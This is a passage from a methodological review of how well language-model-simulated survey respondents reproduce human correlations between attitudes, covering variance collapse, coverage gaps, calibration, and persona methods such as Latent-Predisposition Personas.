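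The decision models' mean correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, with a median of 0.28, close to the human level. But in 13 of the 14 models, the difference between within-subscale and between-subscale correlations was smaller than among people.

A model can therefore get the level of correlation right and the pattern wrong, or the reverse. The typical text-generating model's correlations are too strong, but their pattern is fairly good. GPT-6 Luna's correlations are nearly at the human level in both versions, but its decision version barely separates the subscales. The two versions differ in prompts and sampling as well as output format, so the format may not be the only cause of their different results.

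A mean correlation close to the human one can also hide large errors. In gpt-5.4-mini's answers, total scores for attitudes to change and work performance correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.37 among the employees. A regression fitted to these answers predicted real employees' performance much worse than predicting the average for everyone (R² = −1.79). *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* cites a similar finding by Choi and colleagues, whose simulated respondents exaggerated the correlation between believing misinformation and intending to share it.

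The decision models merge subscales because their answers to different items are connected almost entirely through the profile, which moves most answers in the same direction. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė correlated the average of each probability distribution instead of the rounded answers, the first component explained 52 to 85% of the variance. Rounding removes some of this agreement, which partly explains the near-human level. Drawing answers from the probabilities brought the share of each answer closer to the human share, but weakened the pattern correlation of every decision model, by more than half for seven of them.

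Some decision models also mishandle negatively worded items. Microsoft-Decision-1's average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86 out of 5, while the human average was 1.86. The model answered most of these items as if they were worded positively, so their correlations with other items have the wrong sign.

### Does a narrow spread raise correlations?

A narrower spread does not change correlations by itself. But Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė claim that it inflates them, and this could be true in practice if models with less spread had stronger correlations.

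The follow-up's figures for the decision models do not support the claim that a narrower spread of answers goes with stronger correlations between items. Across the 14 models, the spread and the mean correlation between items have a correlation of +0.47, whereas the claim implies a negative one. The two versions of a model called Decider had the narrowest spread, at 0.24 times the human value, and a mean correlation of 0.23. Clef Flash had nearly twice their spread and a mean correlation of 0.42. Fourteen models are too few to establish that a wider spread goes with stronger correlations, and rounding may have weakened the correlations in the narrowest samples.

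*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) provides a more direct test, with one questionnaire about PCs and another about mobile devices. The variance of the models' answers was about half the human value, yet alpha stayed within 0.02 of the human figure of about 0.94. The study then used a statistical model of the human answers to simulate people whose underlying trait varied as little as it did in the language models' data. This lowered alpha by about 0.055 because, as in classical range restriction, less variation in the trait makes answers less consistent. The language models' alpha did not fall, which suggests that they had also lost variation specific to single items.

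An experiment in the August audit gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Telling six models to use the full scale and answer with a real person's variability raised the standard deviation across each respondent's answers from 0.82 to 0.99, compared with 1.19 among people. The pattern correlation did not improve (0.68 before, 0.66 after). Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did not report whether the level of the correlations changed.

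Another possible explanation is that models leave out the random noise in human answers. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), mean alpha was 0.87 for the models and 0.75 for people, and correcting the human data for noise removed most of the models' apparent exaggeration.

Missing noise may explain part of the higher average correlation, but it does not explain why subscales merge. If all items are equally noisy, removing the noise multiplies every correlation by the same factor, which leaves HTMT unchanged and widens the difference between correlations within and between subscales. Scaling up the correlations of the 100 profiled employees until their mean rose from 0.25 to 0.36 would widen that difference from 0.15 to about 0.22. In the median text-generating model the difference was only 0.17, so correlations between traits had risen by a larger factor than correlations within a trait.

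## Accurate answers and known associations, wrong structure

Comparing correlation matrices is a demanding test of a silicon sample. Researchers more often check whether the sample gives each answer about as often as people do, whether it predicts a particular person's answers, or whether the model can identify which opinions go together. Language models have done fairly well on several of these easier tests, but models that do well on them have not reliably reproduced human correlations in simulated populations.

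### Closer answer shares, weaker correlations

Williams and colleagues tested whether a method that improves answer shares also improves correlations. They steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards ten groups in the World Values Survey: men, women, people over 30, older people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. They did this either with a persona prompt that named the group or with OpinionGPT, which adds a separate set of trained weights to Phi-3 for each group.

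Across 193 questions, OpinionGPT's answer shares were closer to the human ones than unsteered Phi-3's for all ten groups. Persona prompts also brought Phi-3's shares closer for every group except liberals, but OpinionGPT's were the closest for eight of the ten. Persona prompts made Phi-3's already uniform answers even more uniform, while OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than people's.

Persona prompts did better on correlations. The table compares the pattern correlations for single questions, given earlier, with those for the averages of twelve topics.

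| Level | Persona prompts | OpinionGPT | Shuffled human answers | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.158 | 0.090 | −0.004 | 0.999 |
| Topics | 0.240 | −0.018 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separate weights let its versions of the groups diverge, while persona prompts draw on one shared representation of how groups differ. They did not test this explanation. Both methods scored so far below the human benchmark that their ranking matters less than the finding that more accurate answer shares did not bring more accurate correlations.

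The study used one small model and calculated correlations across only ten group averages, which may differ from correlations across individuals. Ten groups also provide less information than the number of questions suggests. If the typical human correlation is about 0.78, as estimated earlier, the groups' averages vary along fewer than two independent dimensions. Men, women and the two age groups each include people from many countries, so their averages are probably near the middle on most questions. The human correlation matrix would then depend mainly on differences between regions and between liberals and conservatives.

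### Moral judgements and musical tastes

Lam and colleagues compared individuals' answers and used a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. Their simulated Singaporeans' average answers were moderately accurate, missing the human averages on a typical question by 0.40 human standard deviations when the model answered in small blocks and by 0.37 when it answered everything at once. But the simulation kept less than a quarter of the human standard deviation, and its associations matched the human pattern at no more than 0.42 for immigration and 0.69 for morality. When Lam and colleagues resampled the real respondents, the associations matched the originals at 0.998 and 1.000. A second, independent sample would score slightly lower than a resample of the same people, but the difference is tiny with 2,012 respondents, so sampling error in the human data cannot explain the simulation's low scores.

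Both the average answers and the associations were more accurate on morality than on immigration. However, some of the accuracy on morality came from removing disagreement among the simulated people. Every one of them gave the lowest possible rating to seven acts, such as theft. Most real Singaporeans also rate these acts very low, so the averages were close.

Lam and colleagues also used multiple correspondence analysis, which maps answers so that two lie close together if the same people tend to choose both. They rotated and rescaled each simulated map to fit the human one as well as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch from 0 (the same shape) to 1 (no resemblance). The mismatch was 0.47 to 0.61 for immigration and 0.74 to 0.76 for morality, compared with almost exactly 0 for resampled human answers. The model did worse on morality by this measure, so which subject it handles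 better depends on the method of comparison.

In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found associations that were right on average but linked the wrong things. They used a 2012 survey that asked Americans which of 17 kinds of music they liked. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and urban or rural residence of 9,249 respondents. Together, the models produced 60 sets of answers per respondent, 554,940 in all.

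The average association between two genres (Cramér's V) was 0.247 in the simulation and 0.264 among people. But across the 136 pairs of genres, the simulated associations had a correlation of only 0.06 with the human ones, while two human samples of this size would have a correlation of about 0.99. Ma and colleagues report that the 0.06 is statistically significant, but an ordinary test on 136 pairs would not distinguish it from zero.

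| Pair of genres | People | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Folk and bluegrass | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Blues and jazz | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Blues and classic rock | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Country and bluegrass | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Hip-hop and folk | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Electronic music and gospel | 0.06 | 0.57 |

The simulation roughly matched some of the strongest associations found in people, including the top two. Many of its errors were strong associations that are very weak among real people. V has no sign, and the simulation's value of 0.59 for hip-hop and folk probably means that simulated people tended to like one and not the other. The models created this opposition by exaggerating mild racial differences in taste. With the other traits held constant, white respondents in the simulation were about 48 percentage points more likely than others to like folk and 43 points less likely to like hip-hop. Among real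 people, the differences were 10 and 11 points.

The answer shares were wrong too. Real respondents liked 24% of the genres on average, while simulated ones liked 40 to 46%, depending on the model. About 97% of simulated people liked classic rock, compared with 51% of real ones. Badly wrong shares can make correct correlations impossible, though correct shares do not guarantee them. A genre that almost everyone likes can hardly be associated with anything else. Given the simulated shares for classic rock and blues, V between them could not have exceeded about 0.32, which is below the human value of 0.40.

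### Respondents unlike any real person

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* compares whole sets of answers instead of pairs of questions. It treats each respondent as a point defined by 100 answers, and the distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers. For each real respondent, the study finds the nearest simulated one. It then takes the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how far away the worst-covered people are, and divides it by the same figure for the distances between real respondents:

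respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(human to nearest simulated) / d₉₅(human to nearest other human)

A value of 1 means that the simulated respondents cover the population as well as another human sample would. When the study replaced the simulated respondents with real people, the average was 1.001 on one survey and 1.000 on the other. A value of 1.25 means that people at the 95th percentile are 25% further from their nearest simulated counterpart than they would be from a real one.

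The human data came from the American part of the World Values Survey (2,594 people) and from the 2024 ANES (5,453 people). The study divided respondents into groups, such as women in their thirties, by up to eight traits. It used 730 groups from the first survey and 603 from the second, each with at least 100 members. Six language models generated 100 respondents for every group. The models answered one question at a time, with up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt.

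For comparison, the study fitted three statistical programs to the human answers in each group. The first drew each answer independently, using the group's answer shares. The second assumed that each group contained two types of people with different answer shares. The third, a Gaussian copula, copied both the answer shares and the correlation between every pair of questions. The table shows the coverage gap before and after the study adjusted the language models' answers to match the human shares in each group.

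| Source | World Values Survey | Adjusted | ANES | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.126–1.150 | 1.277–1.370 | 1.178–1.232 |
| Independent answers | 1.158 | – | 1.250 | – |
| Two types of people | 1.105 | – | 1.143 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | – | 1.091 | – |
| Other real people | 1.001 | – | 1.000 | – |

Before the adjustment, every model did worse than independent answers. This comparison favours the programs, because they had the human answer shares and the models did not. The adjustment removes that advantage, and the models then do slightly better than independent answers.

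The difference between independent answers and the copula shows how much a program can gain by reproducing human correlations within a group. By this rough measure, the adjusted models achieved 7% to 27% of the possible gain on the World Values Survey and 11% to 45% on the ANES. They therefore miss most of the structure among people who share a profile. The coverage gap does not show whether the models' correlations are too weak, too strong or between the wrong questions.

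A second ratio gives some indication of what goes wrong. It compares the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest real one with the distance between real people. For Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the first distance was shorter on both surveys. Their simulated respondents closely resembled some real people and left others without a counterpart, which is what variance collapse would produce. On the ANES, the respondents simulated by GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-20b were 14 to 21% further from the nearest real person than real people were from each other, so many of them must have combined answers in ways that real people rarely do.

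Generating more respondents helps little, because repeated sampling does not add kinds of people that the simulated population lacks. On a subset of the World Values Survey groups, three open models still had coverage gaps between 1.09 and 1.13 with 10,000 simulated respondents per group instead of 100, while the gap for independent answers fell to 1.003. If the trend continued, the models would need an estimated 500,000 to 700,000 simulated respondents to cover 100 real people as well as another 100 real people do.

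Other settings made modest differences. Changing the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 moved the gap by at most 0.033 for any model. Giving the models all of a respondent's earlier answers, instead of up to three, reduced the gap in all twelve combinations of model and survey, but only two combinations became significantly better than independent answers. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generally did better than the smaller models from the same companies. No language model matched the copula in any of these tests.

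### The most accurate guess makes opinions too predictable

Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate particular people instead of demographic profiles. They based each simulation on an interview with a real American, then used it to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire. According to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Park and colleagues warn that such simulations can predict people's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes vary together across the sample. They leave these correlations to future work.

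This can happen because predicting each single answer as accurately as possible often reproduces a population poorly. In the earlier example of two equal-sized parties, 60% of one party and 40% of the other favour each of two policies, and opinions on the two policies are unrelated within each party. The real correlation between those opinions across the whole population is 0.04.

| How the model answers for each person | Correct answers | Correlation between the policies |
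|---|---|---|
| Always gives the party's more common answer | 60% | 1 |
| Draws an answer from the party's shares | 52% | 0.04 |
| Draws an answer from the whole population's shares | 50% | 0 |

The first method is right most often but produces two unanimous blocs. The second reproduces the population exactly but is eight percentage points less accurate. A developer who chooses prompts or models by individual accuracy will therefore tend to favour answers that are too strongly correlated.

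The conflict weakens as the prompt gives more information about the person. If an interview determined every answer, the most accurate predictions would also have the right correlations. Interviews presumably bring a model closer to that point than short profiles do, but an accuracy score does not measure how close.

### What models know about related attitudes

A model could give the wrong correlations because it doesn't know which opinions go together. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) tested directly whether models know this. They had 376 American adults rate 64 statements on social issues from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The correlations between statements ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. Some statements on quite different subjects were correlated. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise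 climate change also tended to agree that more guns are bad for society (a correlation of 0.58).

Ma and Powell then told GPT-4o how an unnamed person had answered one statement and asked it to predict the person's answer to another. They repeated this for all five possible answers, which took 20,160 prompts across all the pairs. They used the correlation between the five given answers and the five predictions as GPT-4o's estimate of how the two attitudes are related.

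These estimates had a pattern correlation of 0.80 with the human values. Similar wording cannot explain much of this result, because the correlation was still 0.77 for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning. Wording did cause some bias. When people's answers to two statements were less related than the statements' similarity would suggest, GPT-4o ranked the relation too high in 64% of cases.

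GPT-4o's estimates clustered near −1 and +1, while the human correlations followed a bell curve. Ma and Powell conclude that GPT-4o overestimates the strength of associations. But this method can give extreme values even when a model's knowledge is perfect. Suppose two attitudes have a correlation of 0.2, and both have an average of 3 and the same standard deviation. People who answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the first statement will average about 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 on the second. These averages barely differ but rise in a straight line, so their correlation with the first answers is 1.

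GPT-4o had to give whole-number answers, and for a relation this weak the best choice would often be to answer 3 every time. GPT-4o changed its answer so readily that it seems to have exaggerated the relation somewhat, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

The clustering also affects how to interpret GPT-4o's score of 0.80. If the human correlations follow a bell curve centred on zero, predictions that give only the correct sign of each correlation would score √(2/π), or about 0.80. GPT-4o's score is therefore weak evidence that it can distinguish stronger associations from weaker ones.

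In a further test, GPT-4o predicted participants' answers from their real answers to other statements. Given their answers to the eight statements most similar in meaning, it chose the exact answer 45.2% of the time, compared with 29.4% for chance and 49.6% for a conventional statistical model trained on the participants' own data. GPT-4o achieved more than three quarters of that model's improvement over chance without training on these participants' data.

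Lee and Wang gave models a real person's answers to one questionnaire and had them complete a second. They also compared the sizes of the correlations. For each of 139 pairs drawn from 15 questionnaires on personality, thinking style and values, with 40 people per pair, they correlated the real scores on the first questionnaire with the simulated scores on the second.

| Model | Pattern correlation | Correct sign | Average error in the correlation | Correlation between a person's real and simulated scores |
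|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 87% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 86% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.70 | 83% | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The pattern scores are better than they look, because correlations estimated from 40 people are imprecise. Even the correlations among 40 real people matched those of the full panel of 2,058 at only 0.81, and the models came fairly close to that score.

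The sizes were much less accurate. Judging by the spread of the human correlations, a simulator that set every correlation to zero would have had an average error of roughly 0.15, smaller than that of any of the three models. If the models' errors follow a bell curve, the simulated correlations would have been spread about one and a half to two and a half times as widely as the human ones. The models got most of the directions right but made many of the correlations too strong, as in the Ma and Powell experiment. Chance variation in samples of 40 accounts for only a small part of the extra spread.

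Given a person's real answers to one questionnaire, the models predicted that person's scores on another poorly. When Llama received a person's answers to the other fourteen questionnaires, the average correlation between real and simulated scores across 19 traits rose to 0.42. Lee and Wang did not compare the models with a statistical method fitted to the panel, so it is unclear how well a simple regression would have predicted the same scores.

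Malone and colleagues covered a wider range of opinions with nine open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models predicted whether each of 5,775 Debate.org users agreed with claims the user had voted on later, based on the user's profile, earlier opinions, or both. The table gives macro F1, a score that weights agreement and disagreement equally and is about 50 for guessing.

| Information in the prompt | All subjects | Religion | Politics | Sports |
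|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 46.4 |
| Profile | 56.0 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 48.4 |
| Earlier opinions | 56.5 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 52.3 |
| Both | 57.8 | 65.7 | 58.5 | 51.8 |

The user's profile and earlier opinions both helped, but even with both, most predictions were only a little better than guessing. The profile helped most on religion and politics, partly because it included the user's religious and political ideology. On sports, earlier opinions were more useful than the profile. The models were small, and a larger one would probably score higher.

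For opinions about music, the score fell from 50.4 with no information to 48.7 with the profile, though the test included only 144 such opinions. But in the simulation by Ma and colleagues, race and age strongly affected musical taste. A model may therefore rely heavily on a label even where the label predicts little about real people.

### From predicting an opinion to simulating a population

These favourable results are compatible with over-correlation because prediction and simulation require different things. Suppose two opinions, measured in standard deviations from their means, have a correlation of 0.2 among people. Then the second opinion y depends on the first opinion x as

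y = 0.2x + 0.98e

where e is everything about the person's second opinion that the first does not predict, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. To get the sign of the correlation right, a model needs to know only that 0.2 is positive. A good pattern correlation requires it to know that 0.2 is more than the figure for some pairs and less than the figure for others. The best guess about a particular person is 0.2x, with nothing added.

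A simulated population also needs e, the variation in the second answer that x doesn't predict. Each simulated person must differ from the best guess by the right amount, and these differences must have the right correlations with the person's other answers. If a model uses the correct 0.2x but gives e a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.98, the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.55 and the standard deviation of the second answer falls to 0.36. The model's best guess of the second answer from the first would still be correct, but its simulated people would be too uniform and too consistent.

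The tests of knowledge also supply real answers. Lee and Wang gave the models people's answers to the first questionnaire, so the prompts contained real differences between people, as they did in the test by Argyle and colleagues. In an ordinary silicon sample, the model has to generate the first answer as well as the second.

If the model answers each question in a new conversation, it cannot apply the associations it has learned between opinions. GPT-4o may associate concern about climate change with support for gun control, but when it answers the question about guns, it has no record of the simulated person's answer about climate change. The correlations in the simulated population then come from the labels in the profiles, as they did in the American surveys.

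Showing the model its earlier answers lets it use this knowledge, but its predictions may still be inconsistent with one another. The correlation between two traits in a population is the same whichever trait comes first, but Lee and Wang found that this was often untrue of the models' predictions. When Qwen predicted conscientiousness from real answers about empathy, the correlation was +0.63, but when it predicted empathy from real answers about conscientiousness, it was −0.41. Across 27 pairs of questionnaires, the agreement between the correlations in the two directions was 0.67 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama, but only 0.14 for Qwen. The small samples of 40 explain some of the disagreement, but not a reversal as large as Qwen's. If a model's predictions are this inconsistent, the correlations in its simulated population will depend on which question it answers first.

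## Attempts to restore human correlations

### Why noise looks like a cure

Random variation in answers weakens the correlations between them, an effect called attenuation. Its size depends on test-retest reliability, the correlation between people's answers to a question and the same people's answers when asked again. If two questions have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, and the random part of each answer is unrelated to everything else, then

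observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ · R₂)

A true correlation of 0.5 therefore appears as 0.25 when both questions have a reliability of 0.5.

If two opinions have an observed correlation of 0.25 among people, whose answers have a reliability of 0.7, the true correlation is 0.36. A simulation with a true correlation of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.5 would produce the same observed correlation. Its respondents' underlying opinions would still be too closely related, but randomness in their answers would hide this. Asking the questions twice would reveal the problem, because the simulated respondents' two sets of answers would agree less than people's do.

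Bang and colleagues therefore measured reliability as well as correlation. For the open models, which give a probability for each option, they could calculate it directly:

R = variance between personas / (variance between personas + average variance within a persona)

They divided the result by the human test-retest correlation, which came from a second interview ten days later on the opinion-piece survey.

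The researchers tested three common remedies: a higher temperature, a diversity instruction reminding the model that real people often hold mixed views that do not follow a party line, and a backstory. The backstory had three versions. The first was a first-person account in the style of Argyle and colleagues, and the second was a life story of about 120 words that the model wrote for each profile. The third used Anthology, a method in which the model writes a pool of self-descriptions and a program matches them to respondents with similar profiles.

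The table gives Qwen's results on the opinion-piece survey, with answer shares matched to the human shares within each party. The last two columns give the results after Bang and colleagues sharpened the answers, which makes each persona choose its most likely answer more often. All values are multiples of the human value.

| Persona | Correlation across issues | Reliability | Correlation after sharpening | Reliability after sharpening |
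|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.66 | 0.94 |
| Higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 | – | – |
| Diversity instruction | 1.06 | 0.44 | 1.59 | 0.93 |
| Argyle-style backstory | 0.86 | 0.33 | 1.86 | 0.95 |
| Life story | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.65 | 0.99 |
| Anthology | 0.66 | 0.59 | – | – |

The diversity instruction and the life story seem to solve the problem only when the personas can answer inconsistently. When they have to answer consistently, their correlations rise to about 1.6 times the human level. Without sharpening, the remedies also exaggerate opinion change. Over ten days, 8.1% of people's answers crossed the scale's midpoint, compared with 14.9 to 18.1% for Qwen's personas.

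Noise does not explain everything these remedies do. Gemma's answers were already nearly fixed, yet at or above human reliability the diversity instruction lowered its correlations across issues from 2.08 to 1.73 times the human level. In the unadjusted answers, however, the instruction weakened correlations across issues by at most about 15%, and it made members of the same party more alike for every model and survey. In GPT-6.1-Sol's answers, for example, the spread within parties fell from 0.41 to 0.33 times the human value. Every persona received the same reminder, which may have moved them all towards the same moderate position.

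Higher temperatures also failed to restore human correlations in a test by Lee and Wang. They raised the temperature of three models to 0.4 above the default and compared the simulated correlations between questionnaires with the human ones. The average error rose for all three models, from 0.41 to 0.47 for Gemma, from 0.25 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.23 to 0.31 for Qwen. The test covered only six pairs of questionnaires with 40 people each, so the exact increases are uncertain.

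Changing the temperature did not restore the range of answers either. Lee and Wang measured this range with entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer and 2.32 bits when five options are equally common. On a six-question scale, people's answers averaged 2.20 bits, while Llama's averaged 1.24 bits without a persona. When each prompt included one real person's answers to a different questionnaire, Llama's average rose to 2.01 bits at the same temperature.

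### Matching known answer shares

Pollsters publish the share of people who gave each answer much more often than they publish individual answers, so a researcher may be able to adjust a simulation to match those shares. This is called calibration. Bang and colleagues calibrated their simulations either to the shares in the whole population or to separate shares for Democrats, independents and Republicans.

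Suppose the simulated answers to a question are 20% opposed, 60% neutral and 20% in favour, while the human shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The method fills the human shares in order, starting with the lowest option (opposed). All the opposed and favourable answers stay as they are. Of the neutral answers, a third become opposed, half stay neutral and a sixth become favourable. The shares now match, and personas who were more favourable than others on this question remain so on average.

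The extra variation is partly noise. A persona that always answered "neutral" now gives one of three answers at random, and may give a different one next time. Some simulations therefore cannot reach human reliability after calibration, however much the researcher sharpens the answers.

Calibration also cannot add correlations that the personas lack. The two invented towns had identical answer shares but opposite correlations, and the same can happen within a party. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) uses a similar example to prove that the answer shares for each question do not determine how answers combine across questions.

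Calibration by party can still remove errors that come from exaggerated party differences. Bang and colleagues measured the distance between the human and simulated correlation matrices, which converts to an RMSE. On the opinion-piece survey, calibrating by party instead of for the whole population lowered the RMSE from 0.23 to 0.17 for Qwen and from 0.36 to 0.28 for Gemma. The RMSE between two human samples was 0.12. But Qwen's 0.17 depended on the model's low reliability and rose to about 0.27 after sharpening.

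Another kind of correction applies only to averages. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used data from 1,466 South Koreans who had rated the accuracy of 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. The researchers used 74 of them as a pilot sample and simulated the rest. Their correction, prediction-powered inference, starts from the pilot average for each claim and adjusts it by the difference the model predicts between the pilot group and everyone else. With one prompt, it moved the average rating of false claims from 1.77 to 2.12, close to the true value of 2.04. With another, it moved the average from 2.01, which was already closer, to 2.12. The method produces one number per question, with no individual answers to correlate.

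### Personas with stable opinions of their own

Bang and colleagues designed Latent-Predisposition Personas (LPP) to supply the stable individual differences that a profile leaves out. The method has seven steps:

1. Start with the usual profile of age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.
2. Draw a level of political engagement at random: high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%.
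3. Decide at random whether each of six values, such as tradition, security and personal achievement, is very, somewhat or not very important to the persona.
4. For each issue, draw a position relative to people with the same general politics. It can be about the same, or somewhat or noticeably more liberal or conservative.
5. Put all this in the prompt, ask each question separately and record the probability of every option.
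6. Sharpen the probabilities so that the persona answers consistently.
7. Calibrate the answers to the human answer shares.

One example prompt describes a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. It describes him as somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate, noticeably more liberal on regulating banks and noticeably more conservative on taxes.

Engagement determines how often such deviations occur. For each issue, a program draws a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For personas with medium engagement, a number within 0.64 of zero means "about the same", which happens on 48% of issues. For personas with low engagement, the limit is 0.24, so they are "about the same" on 19% of issues and noticeably different on about 47%. Highly engaged personas have no deviations. This reflects Converse's account, in which people who follow politics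 closely hold the most connected opinions.

Converse's account is compatible with less engaged people giving consistent answers. In the human retest, independents were the most reliable group (0.75) and strong partisans the least reliable (0.65). Bang and colleagues therefore gave less engaged personas unusual but stable opinions.

Sharpening raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Bang and colleagues set τ to 0.15. If a persona chooses three options with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, sharpening changes these to about 82%, 18% and almost zero. The chance that the persona gives the same answer twice rises from 42% to 70%.

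In the one-factor model introduced earlier, the deviations add unique variance that stays the same when the question is repeated. The method is meant only to make the simulated population realistic. The program draws the deviations without using anyone's real answers, so a simulated person will not share the particular opinions of the real person behind the profile.

### Results at the same reliability

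LPP's correlations were not clearly more accurate than those of the noisier methods. For Qwen on the opinion-piece survey, LPP's RMSE was 0.18, while the other methods ranged from 0.15 to 0.20. Its reliability was higher, at 0.95 times the human level compared with 0.33 to 0.59 times for the others. Across two open models and three surveys, LPP's error was significantly lower than every other method's in only one combination, Gemma on the GSS.

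Bang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should hold reliability constant, since a method could otherwise improve its score by answering at random. They varied how much they sharpened each type of persona and estimated its error at the point where its reliability was 0.9 times that of humans. The table shows these results converted to RMSE. The last column shows how often LPP beat every other method that reached this reliability, across 200 random halves of the test data.

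| Survey and model | Two human samples | LPP | Best other persona | Other persona types that reached 0.9 | LPP had the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion pieces, Qwen | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 5 of 6 | 100% |
| Opinion pieces, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 5 of 6 | 100% |
| GSS, Qwen | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 of 6 | 100% |
| GSS, Gemma | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 2 of 6 | 100% |
| Spending, Qwen | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 2 of 6 | 95% |
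| Spending, Gemma | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 5 of 6 | 76% |

LPP had the lowest error in all six cases, but on the spending survey the 95% intervals for its advantage included zero. LPP also had the lowest error in every case at the lower target of 0.8, which five of the six other types always reached.

On the first two surveys, the best of the other personas in the table had larger errors than a program that used no language model. The program drew every answer independently from the human shares within each party. Its RMSE was 0.21 on the opinion-piece survey and 0.16 on the GSS, although its simulated respondents had almost no stable opinions. LPP did better than this program on all three surveys.

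LPP's remaining error is large. For Qwen on the opinion-piece survey, subtracting the variance that chance would produce leaves a typical error of about 0.13 per correlation, compared with an average human correlation between issues of only about 0.17. Because RMSE combines the pattern and level of correlations, the results show that LPP brings the level closer to the human one but give less evidence about the pattern.

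### Which parts of the personas helped

To find out what caused the improvement, Bang and colleagues removed one component at a time. They also ran a placebo test, replacing the political engagement, values and deviations with hobbies and daily routines, to check whether any extra personal detail would have worked as well. The table gives results for the opinion-piece survey, with every version calibrated by party and sharpened equally. Correlations across issues are shown as multiples of the human value.

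| Persona | RMSE, Qwen | RMSE, Gemma | Correlation across issues, Qwen | Correlation across issues, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LPP | 0.176 | 0.193 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| No issue deviations | 0.194 | 0.247 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| No values | 0.187 | 0.182 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Same deviations at every level of engagement | 0.168 | 0.188 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Hobbies and routines instead | 0.220 | 0.263 | 1.52 | 1.93 |
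| Profile only | 0.258 | 0.284 | 1.63 | 2.08 |

LPP beat the placebo of hobbies and routines, so political content matters. But the placebo alone produced nearly half of Qwen's reduction in error and about a quarter of Gemma's. Giving personas any stable details that distinguish them seems to help somewhat.

Bang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the issue deviations, which account for about two thirds of the reduction in correlations across issues for both models. For Qwen, however, engagement and values without deviations produced more than three quarters of the reduction in RMSE. The prompt sentence describing low engagement may explain part of this, because it also says that the person's opinions often do not fit a single ideology.

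Linking deviations to engagement slightly raised the error on this survey but helped on the spending survey. There, Qwen's correlations between issues were 0.91 times the human level with the link and 0.58 times without it.

Another experiment tested whether the language model contributes to these gains. A program shifted the answer probabilities of ordinary personas by the same random deviations, without mentioning them in the prompt. At matched reliability, this gave Qwen an RMSE of 0.18, close to LPP's 0.17. Gemma's RMSE was 0.26, the same as with the profile alone and higher than LPP's 0.18. A simple statistical adjustment could therefore reproduce most of the prompt's effect for Qwen, while Gemma's improvement depended on how the model interpreted the description.

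The models did not extend deviations to issues the prompt left out. When the prompt gave deviations only for climate, banks and infrastructure, Qwen's correlations involving veterans' care and taxes were 1.53 times the human level, versus 1.55 for ordinary personas. Giving deviations for all five issues lowered the ratio to 1.21, so a researcher has to list every issue in advance.

### Where the personas still fail

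On GPT-6.1-Sol, LPP did worse than the much simpler diversity instruction when Bang and colleagues calibrated by party, with an RMSE of 0.23 compared with 0.20. The model applied each deviation to every question on the issue, which made correlations within issues 2.05 times as strong as among people. When the researchers calibrated to the whole population's shares, LPP did better than the best alternative, with an RMSE of 0.26 compared with 0.41. Sharpening was not available for this model because it returned only answers, not probabilities.

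Unlike Qwen's noisy personas, Gemma's were too consistent. With LPP, only 0.4% of Gemma's answers changed sides between two runs, compared with 8.1% of people's answers over ten days. Bang and colleagues chose the amount of sharpening for Qwen and did not adjust it for Gemma.

LPP also reduced the effect of news items on the models' answers, but the effect remained larger than in humans. Without calibration or sharpening, the average effect of a relevant item fell from 0.64 to 0.39 standard deviations for Qwen and from 0.45 to 0.31 for Gemma, compared with 0.10 for humans.

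All three surveys concern American politics, where the division between the two parties matters most. The deviations are defined relative to people with similar politics, and nobody has tested whether this works in countries with many parties, or for personality, musical taste or philosophy.

### Training on philosophers' answers

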